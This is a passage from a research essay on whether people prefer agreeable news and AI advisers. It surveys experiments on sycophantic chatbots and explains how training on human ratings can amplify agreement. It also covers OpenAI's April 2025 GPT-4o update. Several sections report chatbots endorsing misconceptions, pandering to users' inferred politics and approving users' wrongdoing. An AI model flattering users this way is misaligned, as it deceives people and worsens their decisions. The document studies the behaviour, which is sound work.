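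These figures combine political news with other content, such as weather forecasts, that people have little reason to avoid on an opponent's site. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* (Mangold, Schoch and Stier, 2024) separated the two by classifying the articles that more than 7,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States opened in the spring of 2019. For non-political news, the isolation index was low in all six countries. For American political articles that people kept open for at least two minutes, it approached 30 points, the level at which segregation researchers traditionally begin to describe groups as enclaves. American conservatives were the most concentrated group, and many of them relied heavily on Fox News or outlets further to the right.

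But few people read much about politics. News made up between 0.8% and 2.7% of website visits, depending on the country, and at least half of the participants in each country never spent two minutes on a single political article. Indifference therefore partly explains why people's news diets overlap. Mangold and colleagues also judged an outlet's slant by the politics of its visitors, so their results show that the two sides read different sites, but not that either side accepted less accurate news.

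Kmetty and colleagues checked whether the sorting gets worse over time. They collected five years of Google browsing histories from 618 Hungarians and again found more segregation in political news than in news generally, but the effect was weak and the level stayed stable. The participants were volunteers from an online panel and may not represent the whole country, but the result is evidence against the idea that people who freely choose their sources become steadily more segregated.

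*Partisan temporal selective news avoidance*, by Heseltine, Barnehl and Wojcieszak, is the recent tracking study most directly relevant to unwelcome news. It followed 2,462 Americans over nine months and more than 27 million website visits to test what people did when the news was bad for their own party. *Democrats and Republicans show different reactions to unfavorable news* (Petrova, 2026) reports that in these periods, Democrats read about as much news as before but moved from politics and economics to sport, crime and entertainment. When the news was bad for Republicans, they read slightly more of it, mainly from conservative outlets.

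People in both groups tended to stop reading news sooner after opening an article that was negative about their own party, much as a customer might leave a candid adviser. But Heseltine and colleagues found that negative news about either party shortened the session, so part of the effect may be weariness with bad news of any kind. People also read a larger share of hard news and negative stories before they stopped. Republicans read more bad news about their own side, though often on friendly sites, which suggests that some people will accept unwelcome news from a source they consider an ally.

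The data come only from desktop and laptop computers in 2019, so they don't show what people did on their phones. The news that year was worse for Republicans than for Democrats, so the differences between the parties may not last.

### An experiment that separates agreement from accuracy

Browsing records can't show whether people choose news they agree with because they like agreement or because they take agreement as a sign of accuracy. To separate these motives, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, ran an experiment with about 5,000 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in 2020. They changed participants' beliefs about one newspaper, the *Boston Herald*. Few participants had read it, and many had no firm opinion of its politics.

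The first experiment concerned a Democratic bill for a $15 minimum wage. Everyone learned that Congress's non-partisan budget office expected the bill to lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. Half then learned that a *Herald* article had reported only the job losses, a selection that favours Republicans. The other half learned that a *Herald* article had reported both effects. Both articles were real, so the researchers did not have to deceive anyone.

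The second experiment reversed the direction of the bias. The budget office had estimated that a Republican healthcare plan would cut the deficit by more than $100 billion and increase the number of uninsured people by over 20 million. One group learned that the *Herald* had reported only the rise in the uninsured, which favours Democrats, and the other group learned that it had reported both numbers. The instructions never mentioned bias or accuracy.

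Everyone could then sign up for a free weekly newsletter with the *Herald*'s three top articles on economic policy, sent for a month. Signing up required only a little attention and added one message a week. In a separate test with the *New York Times*, people who signed up for a similar newsletter were willing to pay about 26% more for a year's subscription than people who declined it, so the choice seems to reflect real demand.

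| Voters | Slant they learned about | Sign-ups when coverage was balanced | Change in sign-ups | Change in perceived accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | Right-wing | 18.1% | −8.6 points | −0.90 |
| Biden | Left-wing | 18.9% | −2.6 points (not significant) | −0.72 |
| Trump | Left-wing | 19.1% | −5.2 points | −0.54 |
| Trump | Right-wing | 16.2% | +0.5 points (not significant) | −0.17 |

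Hostile slant cut demand by between a quarter and a half, while friendly slant made no clear difference. Neither accuracy nor agreement alone explains this pattern, since readers who cared only about accuracy should have avoided both kinds of slant, and readers who cared only about agreement should have been drawn to friendly slant. The evidence is weaker for Trump voters, whose drop in demand is statistically significant only when the researchers control for characteristics such as age and education.

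Trump voters also thought that right-wing slant made the newsletter only slightly less accurate, whereas they marked it down heavily for left-wing slant. This is inference from agreement at work, and it means that some of the difference in demand could come from honest beliefs about quality. To allow for that, Chopra and colleagues fitted a model in which a person signs up when

*u* = *ū* + α*s* + β*b* + ε

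is at least zero. Here *s* is how accurate the person thinks the newsletter is, *b* is how far it leans towards their side, *ū* is a baseline, and ε covers everything else. The weights α and β measure how much people care about accuracy and about agreement.

The estimated weights were 0.24 for accuracy and 0.35 for agreement, so accuracy made up about 41% of the total. The difference is too small to rule out equal weights. For Biden voters alone, the weights were 0.20 and 0.37. Multiplying these by the changes in belief shows why the direction of slant mattered so much. Right-wing slant lowered the newsletter's appeal by 0.18 through accuracy and 0.32 through disagreement. Left-wing slant lowered it by 0.15 through accuracy but raised it by 0.11 through agreement, so the two effects almost cancelled.

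So people have a preference for agreement that their beliefs about accuracy can't explain, and a preference for accuracy that is about as strong. Chopra and colleagues also found that people without a college degree gave agreement more weight than graduates did. They had not planned that comparison, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

People didn't say they wanted slanted news. Those who had learned about selective reporting mentioned accuracy less often when they explained their choice, and gave vaguer reasons instead. This fits Shulman's suggestion that a seller of agreeable advice would need a respectable pretext.

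### Choosing a chatbot's politics

Researchers have begun offering people partisan chatbots in experiments. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots that checked political headlines. One searched left-leaning news sites and took a left-wing perspective, while the other searched right-leaning sites and took a right-wing perspective. In one of their studies, 293 Americans chose between the two after seeing examples of the outlets each relied on, such as *The Guardian* for the left-wing chatbot and Fox News for the right-wing one.

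The left-leaning chatbot attracted 89% of liberals, and the right-leaning one attracted 64% of conservatives. But 75% of moderates also chose the left-leaning chatbot, presumably because they thought better of its sources, and some liberals may have chosen it for the same reason rather than because it agreed with them. No neutral chatbot was offered, so nobody could show a preference for one. He and colleagues cite preliminary research on the social network X, where users can ask either Grok, which its developer has tried to make less "woke", or the more neutral Perplexity to check a claim. Republicans there tended to choose Grok.

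Conservatives who chose the right-leaning chatbot unknowingly gave up a little accuracy. That chatbot labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for the other chatbot.

In the other study, everyone had to use both chatbots, and people listened even to the one they would probably have avoided. A correct verdict raised trust in true headlines by almost one point on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by about 0.8 points. The chatbot's politics made little difference, except that people trusted true but politically distant headlines less readily when the chatbot seemed distant too. Wrong verdicts also persuaded people. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it.

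An explicit warning about bias has more effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), researchers told some participants about political donations and remarks by the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, before ChatGPT tried to correct a misconception about economics. When this information suggested a bias against the participant's party, ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive.

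Whether people seek agreement may also depend on whether they are given options to choose from. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* describes three studies of political conversations with ChatGPT. When people wrote their own questions, there was limited evidence that they sought agreement and none that they avoided disagreement. When they picked from a list of arguments, they favored those that supported their views. They also rated answers that contradicted them as the least credible, and such answers led them to look for more support. People may therefore begin with an open question and start looking for agreement only after the answer contradicts them.

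### When a source writes for one reader

People have a moderate preference overall for news that agrees with their views. The preference is strongest for political content, among American partisans who follow politics closely, and among people who care about a belief but don't feel secure in it. Many others hardly read political news, and few people completely avoid news from the other side.

A newspaper has a commercial reason to restrain its slant, because a slant that pleases some readers may offend others. If a paper's potential readers were half Biden voters and half Trump voters, and they responded exactly as people did in the newsletter experiment, a slant in either direction would reduce demand by about four percentage points on average. A chatbot that gave each reader the slant they favoured would lose only about one point, which is too small for the experiment to distinguish from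 zero. Personalisation would therefore remove most of the loss in demand, but it would not make slant increase demand.

Competition could reward friendly slant if readers didn't notice it. In the newsletter experiment, people knew what the newspaper had left out, and friendly slant still made them think it less accurate. Chatbot users usually have no list of omitted facts, and rival publications can't read private conversations to point out what is missing. In the model for Biden voters, friendly slant that left perceived accuracy unchanged would raise the newsletter's appeal by 0.11 instead of lowering it slightly.

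Chatbots can already tailor their answers in this way. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the political views it could infer from a user's saved information, even on unrelated questions. In *AI Pandering*, researchers had chatbots talk to invented liberal and conservative users. The chatbots recommended different news sources to the two groups and eventually endorsed the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. Unlike newspaper readers, who have to choose a partisan source, these users could be given one without asking for it.

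People also have more reason to want candour from a personal adviser than from a newspaper. A voter who believes a misleading article about the minimum wage suffers almost no harm from it, since a single vote rarely changes anything. If the same voter asks an adviser whether to take a job in another city, they could lose years to a misleading answer. Hart and colleagues found that people sought out unwelcome information when it served a goal, so evidence from political news probably overstates how much agreement people will want from an adviser when their own money or health depends on the answer.

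## Measuring whether people prefer AI that agrees with them

Several teams have run experiments in which people discuss matters such as a quarrel, a job or an investment with more and less agreeable AI systems, then rate the systems or choose between them. The results seem to conflict. In one experiment, most people chose the more flattering system, while in another, people liked a chatbot less after the researchers made it flatter them more.

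Much of the conflict arises because the teams compared different systems. Users can prefer a flattering system to one that scolds them and still prefer an ordinary chatbot to both. The most useful comparison for predicting the market is with the default model, because customers already have it and any rival, blunter or more flattering, has to win them away from it.

Asking people what they want from AI doesn't settle whether they prefer AI that agrees with them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. The respondents may well have meant it and still dislike a truthful answer when they get one.

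### How agreeable the default already is

The best-known figure comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11 leading models published in *Science*. The paper reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did. This appears to be a relative increase, so if humans approved of 39% of actions, the models would approve of about 58%.

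The 49% figure is a difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is much larger. On 3,027 general advice questions, human advisers affirmed the asker's action 39% of the time and the models did so about 87% of the time on average, more than twice as often. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that this 48-point average gap ranged from 38 to 55 points across models. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, the 49% also covers 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues picked only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate there was zero, and a percentage increase over zero can't be calculated.

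The 87% figure calls for some caution because it counts only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, which the median model gave to 885 of the 3,027 questions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, tried other ways of counting the vaguer replies and found the same pattern. The human replies came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, which may be blunter than a friend. The team ran its tests between March and August 2025, on models that developers have since replaced.

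On the Reddit posts, the models said the author was not at fault 51% of the time. A model with more lenient standards than Reddit's could do that without any tendency to agree with users. To help separate the two explanations, Naveed and Fain described 1,591 conflicts from both sides and counted how often a model told both parties they were not at fault. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, did so in 25% of cases by default. It still did so in 19% when instructed to put accuracy first, so part of the 25% may reflect leniency or conflicts in which nobody behaved badly.

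Other tests showed a larger gap between the default version and what the same model could do. When a user had stated an opinion, the default version gave a matching answer 72% to 80% of the time, depending on the subject, where 50% would be neutral. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer to a factual question, the default version ended with the correct answer 60% of the time and the accuracy-first version 82%. On ordinary exam questions without pressure, the two scored about the same.

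### Approval compared with condemnation

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how people respond to approval. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. Reddit users had blamed the author of each post, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. Some participants read GPT-4o's approving reply, and others read a version rewritten to blame the author. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat.

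People preferred the approving system in all three. In the live chat, they rated its answers 0.46 points (9%) higher on a seven-point scale. They also said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions, by 0.61 points (13%). They trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more.

According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one version in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both verdicts were fixed before the user typed anything, so the critical version was not a candid adviser. Someone who had behaved well could still get that version and would have good reason to rate it badly.

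The imagined conflicts were a fairer test because the disapproving reply matched the forum's judgement. Participants still rated the approving reply higher for quality, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other.

The first experiment also varied tone separately from content, making some replies sound like a close friend and others like a machine. The friendly style did not significantly change how people rated the quality of the reply or whether they would return. It mattered only for trust in the system's integrity, which approval raised less when the reply was warm. This is fairly good evidence that people were reacting to the verdict and not just to an unfriendly tone. A developer probably couldn't remove the whole penalty for bad news by delivering it kindly.

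It's unclear from these ratings whether people enjoyed the agreement or took it as a sign of competence. According to Stanford's account, participants called the approving and disapproving systems objective at the same rate, so many seem to have taken approval for an impartial judgment.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, and they note that people often read neutral replies as approval. They did check that their approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial systems do. The live chat therefore roughly compares an ordinary 2025 chatbot with one that always blames the user, and it would be surprising if people had preferred the second.

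### When people could try three styles

In the last of five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans each described a personal situation they wanted advice about. They had three exchanges with each of three unlabelled AI systems, then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic system supported the user's view, the challenging one questioned it and offered counterarguments, and the neutral one set out several perspectives without taking a side.

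People chose the sycophantic system 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected from random picking. The paper's test statistic implies that they chose the other two about 25% and 20% of the time. Neither the topic nor the order in which people tried the systems made a difference.

People who chose the sycophantic system were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than anyone else to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging system more often said it gave the most objective advice. People who chose the sycophantic system seem to have done so more because they liked agreement than because they took it as a sign of good advice. These motives are hard to separate completely, since an adviser who has misunderstood the situation is also likely to give bad advice.

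People may not know in advance that they will want emotional support and recognition of their strengths from an AI. In another of the five studies, participants rated both as much more important when seeking advice from someone close to them than from an AI. Yet when people talked to the systems, they rated the sycophantic one higher than the neutral one on both, but no higher on practical advice or new perspectives.

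The choice experiment did not offer an ordinary chatbot as an option. Because AI models tend to agree with users by default, Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral system by using a second AI step to remove validating language from the replies. People who rejected the neutral system may have missed the encouragement an ordinary chatbot offers, and might have been happy with an adviser that encouraged them while disagreeing with them.

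Three exchanges are also very few, and people might tire of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran a three-week study in which 1,364 people either used an AI with one of the three styles or, in a control group, were assigned no AI. Those with an AI held 12 conversations about personal matters. The topics involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, where easy approval could do harm. People with the sycophantic system consistently found it more helpful and understanding, and they felt increasingly understood over the three weeks.

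But participants with the challenging system did not drop out significantly more often. Across the three styles, about 84% of participants completed every session. The researchers paid them to take part, with a $10 bonus for finishing, so we can't conclude that they would have come back without pay. The result may be a better guide to workplaces, where an employer can pay people to consult an adviser that challenges them.

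### More flattery than the default

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, started with an ordinary chatbot and made it more flattering. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, including how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some money, what a taxpayer owed, and what to pay for two bags of coffee. Most of the decisions carried real financial rewards.

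Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then made their final choice immediately. For others, they first spent about three minutes with either a chatbot that imitated the style of products like ChatGPT or one that was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary version was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, which the researchers found was typical of current models. The extra instruction increased that share to 77% and made the chatbot more agreeable and flattering in all 30 decisions.

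People rated the more flattering version of the chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again for a later conversation, although that difference was significant only at the 10% level. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want, and do not conclude that users dislike sycophancy.

The question about reuse was more realistic than most because, for a random 1% of participants, the answer determined which chatbot they got. But it measured preferences only roughly. Participants could ask for "the same" or "a different" chatbot without knowing what the different one would be like, and switching changed both the underlying model (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2) and the amount of flattery. They also couldn't ask for a version more candid than the ordinary one.

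Naveed and Fain had 200 Americans discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The accuracy-first version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and change its position only if the user gave a good reason. The default version had no special instructions. The mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons why the user might be right and raised concerns gently, and the strongly sycophantic version put agreement ahead of factual accuracy.

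The table shows the five-point ratings from these discussions alongside results from the factual test in which a simulated user keeps pushing a wrong answer.

| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Respect, compared with accuracy-first | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 82% | – | – |
| Default | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
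| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the accuracy-first version well below the others and trusted it about half a point less than the default. Versions more sycophantic than the default did not score significantly higher on any of these measures, even though the most sycophantic one gave up almost every correct answer under pressure. Each version had only about 50 users, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of a quarter of a point.

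The participants never saw the factual test. They discussed questions on which reasonable people differ, so they had no way to tell whether the accuracy-first version was right. To them, it was mainly the version that disagreed more. Naveed and Fain also varied tone and agreement together, so people may have rated the accuracy-first version lower because it sounded cold. Cheng and colleagues found that tone made little difference, which counts against that explanation, but they tested it on written replies to imagined quarrels.

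### What the advice does to decisions

A preference for agreeable advice would matter less if the advice were harmless. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the most informative on this point, because it includes decisions that people made without any AI. To estimate the effect of the ordinary chatbot, they fitted the equation

choice = α + β₀·*up* + β₁·*chat*·*up* + β₂·*chat*·*down* + ε

Here *up* and *down* indicate which way the person first leaned, for example towards giving a lot or a little, and *chat* indicates whether they then talked to the chatbot. Without a chat, the two groups' final choices differed by β₀, or 1.03 standard deviations. If the chatbot pushed people further the way they already leaned, β₁ would be positive and β₂ negative.

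On average, the chatbot moved people against their leanings. People who leaned towards a higher choice chose 0.11 standard deviations lower after the chat, and people who leaned towards a lower one chose 0.10 higher. These shifts narrowed the gap between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The estimate pointed in this direction for 25 of the 30 decisions, and only the decision about the price of coffee gave a clear hint of the opposite. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, 82% thought that the chatbot would widen the gap.

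A biased adviser can still be informative. If 62% of its points support what you already think, you are more likely to have overlooked the other 38%. You may also discount its encouragement, as an employer discounts good grades from a school that gives everyone an A. In decisions with a correct answer, chatting with the AI reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

Part of the effect is mechanical. In a yes-or-no decision, someone who already leans towards yes can hardly become more extreme, so almost any disturbance narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the three yes-or-no choices with a measure of how certain people were, the estimate fell to 0.13, which was still clearly different from zero.

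After the more flattering chat, the gap was about as wide as it would have been with no chat. The extra flattery cancelled the shift without making people's views more extreme. Users also rated this version less useful, which suggests they at least vaguely noticed that they were getting less out of it.

Advice about personal conflicts may be different. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, people who talked to the approving system felt 25% more in the right than people who talked to the condemning one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences were larger in the imagined conflicts, where 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

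Everyone in those experiments got a verdict, so the results can't show whether approval made people more stubborn or condemnation made them more contrite. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic system with a neutral one. A single conversation with the sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The study didn't measure willingness to apologise, but its results suggest that condemnation may account for much of the earlier difference. Even so, someone who has behaved badly loses something if their adviser doesn't tell them.

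Political opinions seem hard to shift with an ordinary chatbot. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues on the psychological effects of sycophantic chatbots. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on attitudes to four polarised issues, while versions explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge sometimes did.

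After three weeks, people who used Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic system were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral system (5.5 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. Agreeable advice may therefore increase demand for itself by making friends seem like hard work in comparison.

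Candid feedback doesn't always produce better work either. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. People with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words to each email, compared with 9 for those with the default. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, so preferring the easier adviser for a task like this isn't obviously a mistake.

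### Does approval level off?

The four main studies covered different parts of the range from blunt to flattering:

| Study | Least agreeable version | Ordinary default | Most agreeable version | Which did people favour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Always condemned the user | Only approximately, as the approving version | Approved about as often as commercial systems | The approving version |
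| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice study | Challenged the user | Absent | Supported the user's views | The supportive version, by a majority |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | The default itself | Present | Gave extra support to the user's leaning | The default |
| Naveed and Fain | Put accuracy first | Present | Agreed even against the facts | Any of the other three over accuracy-first |

All four rows would fit the hypothesis that approval rises as a system moves from challenging its users to behaving like today's default models, and then levels off or falls slightly. This is an inference from separate experiments with different tasks and measures, none of which establishes it alone. If it is right, a developer would lose approval by making its adviser more candid than the default but would gain none by making it more flattering. Competition would then keep advisers about as flattering as they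 are now.

That would be better than what *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts in its steelman, but it would still have a drawback. In Naveed and Fain's factual test, staying at the default meant 22 fewer correct answers in every hundred.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment comes closest to a proper test because participants had a stake in their choices, but it lacks a version more candid than the default. Adding one would show whether people penalise candour when they are trying to make a good decision. Naveed and Fain had all the versions, including a more candid one, but collected ratings rather than choices. Ibrahim and colleagues did not include a default version, though they did collect choices.

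The results in the table have other possible explanations. Naveed and Fain's default scored 4.4 out of 5 for satisfaction, leaving a more flattering version little room to improve, so the scale may partly explain why ratings levelled off. It can't explain why ratings fell in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. But most of the decisions in that experiment were practical, and people choosing investments may simply want less flattery than people who have just fallen out with a sister. In personal matters, approval might keep rising as flattery increases well past the default, and none of these experiments rules that out.

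Averages may also hide differences among users. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice study, about 45% of people chose a system other than the flattering one after only a few minutes with each. If a fifth or a quarter of users reliably wanted an adviser that doesn't take their side, that would be plenty to keep one in business.

### Ratings, intentions, choices and money

Most of this evidence consists of ratings and stated intentions, which had no consequences for the participants. The choices people made in Ibrahim and colleagues' study were somewhat closer to market behavior, and the answers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study had a small chance of taking effect. No participants in the four experiments were asked to pay for an adviser, cancel one or switch from one they already used.

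This could matter a great deal, because participants' approval of a system sometimes didn't match how much they used it. Naveed and Fain's participants liked the accuracy-first version least, but they exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others (3.6 per discussion, against 3.4 for the default). Ibrahim and colleagues' participants kept talking to a challenging system for three weeks. Ratings, like the likes and shares in the news experiments, may therefore overstate how much candour would hurt a developer.

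The experiments could also understate the problem, because the *Science* study examined only brief conversations. Dana Calacci, a Pennsylvania State University researcher who did not work on the study, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone interacts with a model, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

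A little evidence comes from real use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 1.5 million conversations and found cases in which the AI had undermined a user's ability to make decisions, according to The Decoder. Some users became emotionally dependent or treated the chatbot as an authority, and at first they rated even these conversations positively. These ratings are more realistic than those from an experiment because they come from people with real problems. But the conversations differed in many ways besides how much the system agreed, so the ratings can't isolate a preference for agreement.

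Researchers at Bocconi University, Stanford and Sciences Po have registered a trial, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, that could help explain why people rate agreeable answers highly. Participants answer multiple-choice questions on English, mathematics, politics and society. For most questions, they then see an AI's response, estimate the chance that it is correct and give it up to five stars, with incentives to do both carefully. The researchers also vary when participants learn the correct answers. If participants who already know they were wrong still give more stars to an AI that agreed with them, they like agreement itself. If the extra stars disappear once participants know, they were probably rewarding what they took to be accuracy.

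## Tracing how user approval shapes an AI product

Developers train their systems to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly, and they compare users' reactions to new versions before deciding which to release. Users' preference for agreement can therefore shape a product even if nobody at the company wants it to.

### From ratings to training

A chatbot begins as a model that has learned to predict text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on good answers written by people or by other models. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.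 The company decides how much weight to give each signal.

Raters can't read every answer a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for them. Raters pick the better of two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers they pick. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters tend to pick agreeable answers, the reward model will score agreement highly and the chatbot will become more agreeable.

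Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, checked whether raters did this. The study first appeared in October 2023 and covers models of that period, such as Claude 2 and GPT-4. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from data Anthropic had collected to make its assistants more helpful. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature affected a rater's choice.

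Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but the effect was small. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

In another test, the researchers compared answers that endorsed 266 common misconceptions with answers that corrected them. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement higher than a bare correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me") 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, although for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters showed a similar pattern and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

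Those human raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so vanity can't explain most of their mistakes. They had no internet access to check the claims, and they probably picked the false answer because it convinced them. Raters can prefer an answer that agrees with a misconception because they don't know it is wrong, the same difficulty that Prendergast's boss had with her analyst.

### How a 55% preference becomes an 88% habit

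Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model can either agree or correct the user. Before reinforcement learning, it does each half the time. When raters see both answers, they pick the one that agrees 55% of the time.

Most reward models assume that one answer's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

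chance that the agreeing answer wins = 1 / (1 + e^−gap)

For that chance to be 55%, the gap has to be ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. The number's only meaning is that it reproduces the raters' choices.

Training then looks for the mix of answers that maximises

average reward − 0.1 × departure from the original model

Developers subtract the second term because a model trained to maximize reward without limit may drift into odd answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. They usually measure how far the model has moved from its original mix of answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the mix stays the same and grows as it changes. The best mix multiplies the original odds of agreement by e^(gap/0.1), which is about 7.4. The original odds were 1 to 1, so the new odds are 7.4 to 1, and the model agrees about 88% of the time.

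It stops at 88% because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. Moving from 50% to 88% raises the average reward by about 0.077 and incurs a penalty of 0.033. Moving from 50% to 100% would raise the reward by 0.100, but the penalty would be 0.069.

The weight on the penalty makes a large difference:

| Penalty weight | Share of agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
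| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the chatbot agrees exactly as often as the raters preferred agreement, while a smaller weight magnifies their slight preference and makes the chatbot agree more often than that. Training would also magnify a slight preference for truth. If raters picked the answer that corrected the user 55% of the time, a weight of 0.1 would reduce agreement from 50% to 12%.

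The effect of this training also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief beforehand. A model that knows its facts well might start at 1%, and the same training would raise that to just 7%.

The example assumes that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another, that the reward model matches the raters perfectly, that training finds the best possible mix, and that no other signal affects the result. The last assumption is the least realistic. If raters also rewarded truthfulness enough to give a truthful answer a 54% chance of winning when nothing else differed, the net gap in favour of agreement would fall to about 0.04, and training would move the mix only to 60:40. The effect of the 0.1 weight also depends on the scale of the rewards, which a developer can change. The 88% therefore illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any product.

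### When training makes a model less sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general conditions under which training on human feedback makes a model more sycophantic. When training pressure is weak, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average than correcting ones. When the pressure is strong, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase it, even if correcting answers earn more on average.

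Agreement can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than correction, if raters punish blatant flattery much more than they favour the subtle kind. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 55% of the time in nine out of ten pairs but only 5% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the flattery there is absurd. The average reward gap between agreement and correction is then 0.9 × ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.95), or about −0.11, so training would favour correction.

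Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score.

They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept only the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from larger batches increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and reduced it on the rest. This helps explain the mixed effects in Sharma and colleagues' study, where picking the answer that Claude 2's reward model scored highest reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. Reinforcement learning increased some kinds,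 but the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier stages of training probably also contributed.

Answers that corrected the user scored higher on most of the questions, which is evidence against the idea that rewarding approval always discourages candour. But the questions had known answers, and a reward model may be better at identifying true statements about history than good advice about a marriage.

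Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without having tested it, that a system becomes more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. An independent rater may not share the user's misconception.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI collected that kind of rating through ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that used this feedback as an additional reward signal. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory.

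According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". So the company had unintentionally weakened its existing counterweight to users' approval. The resulting model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

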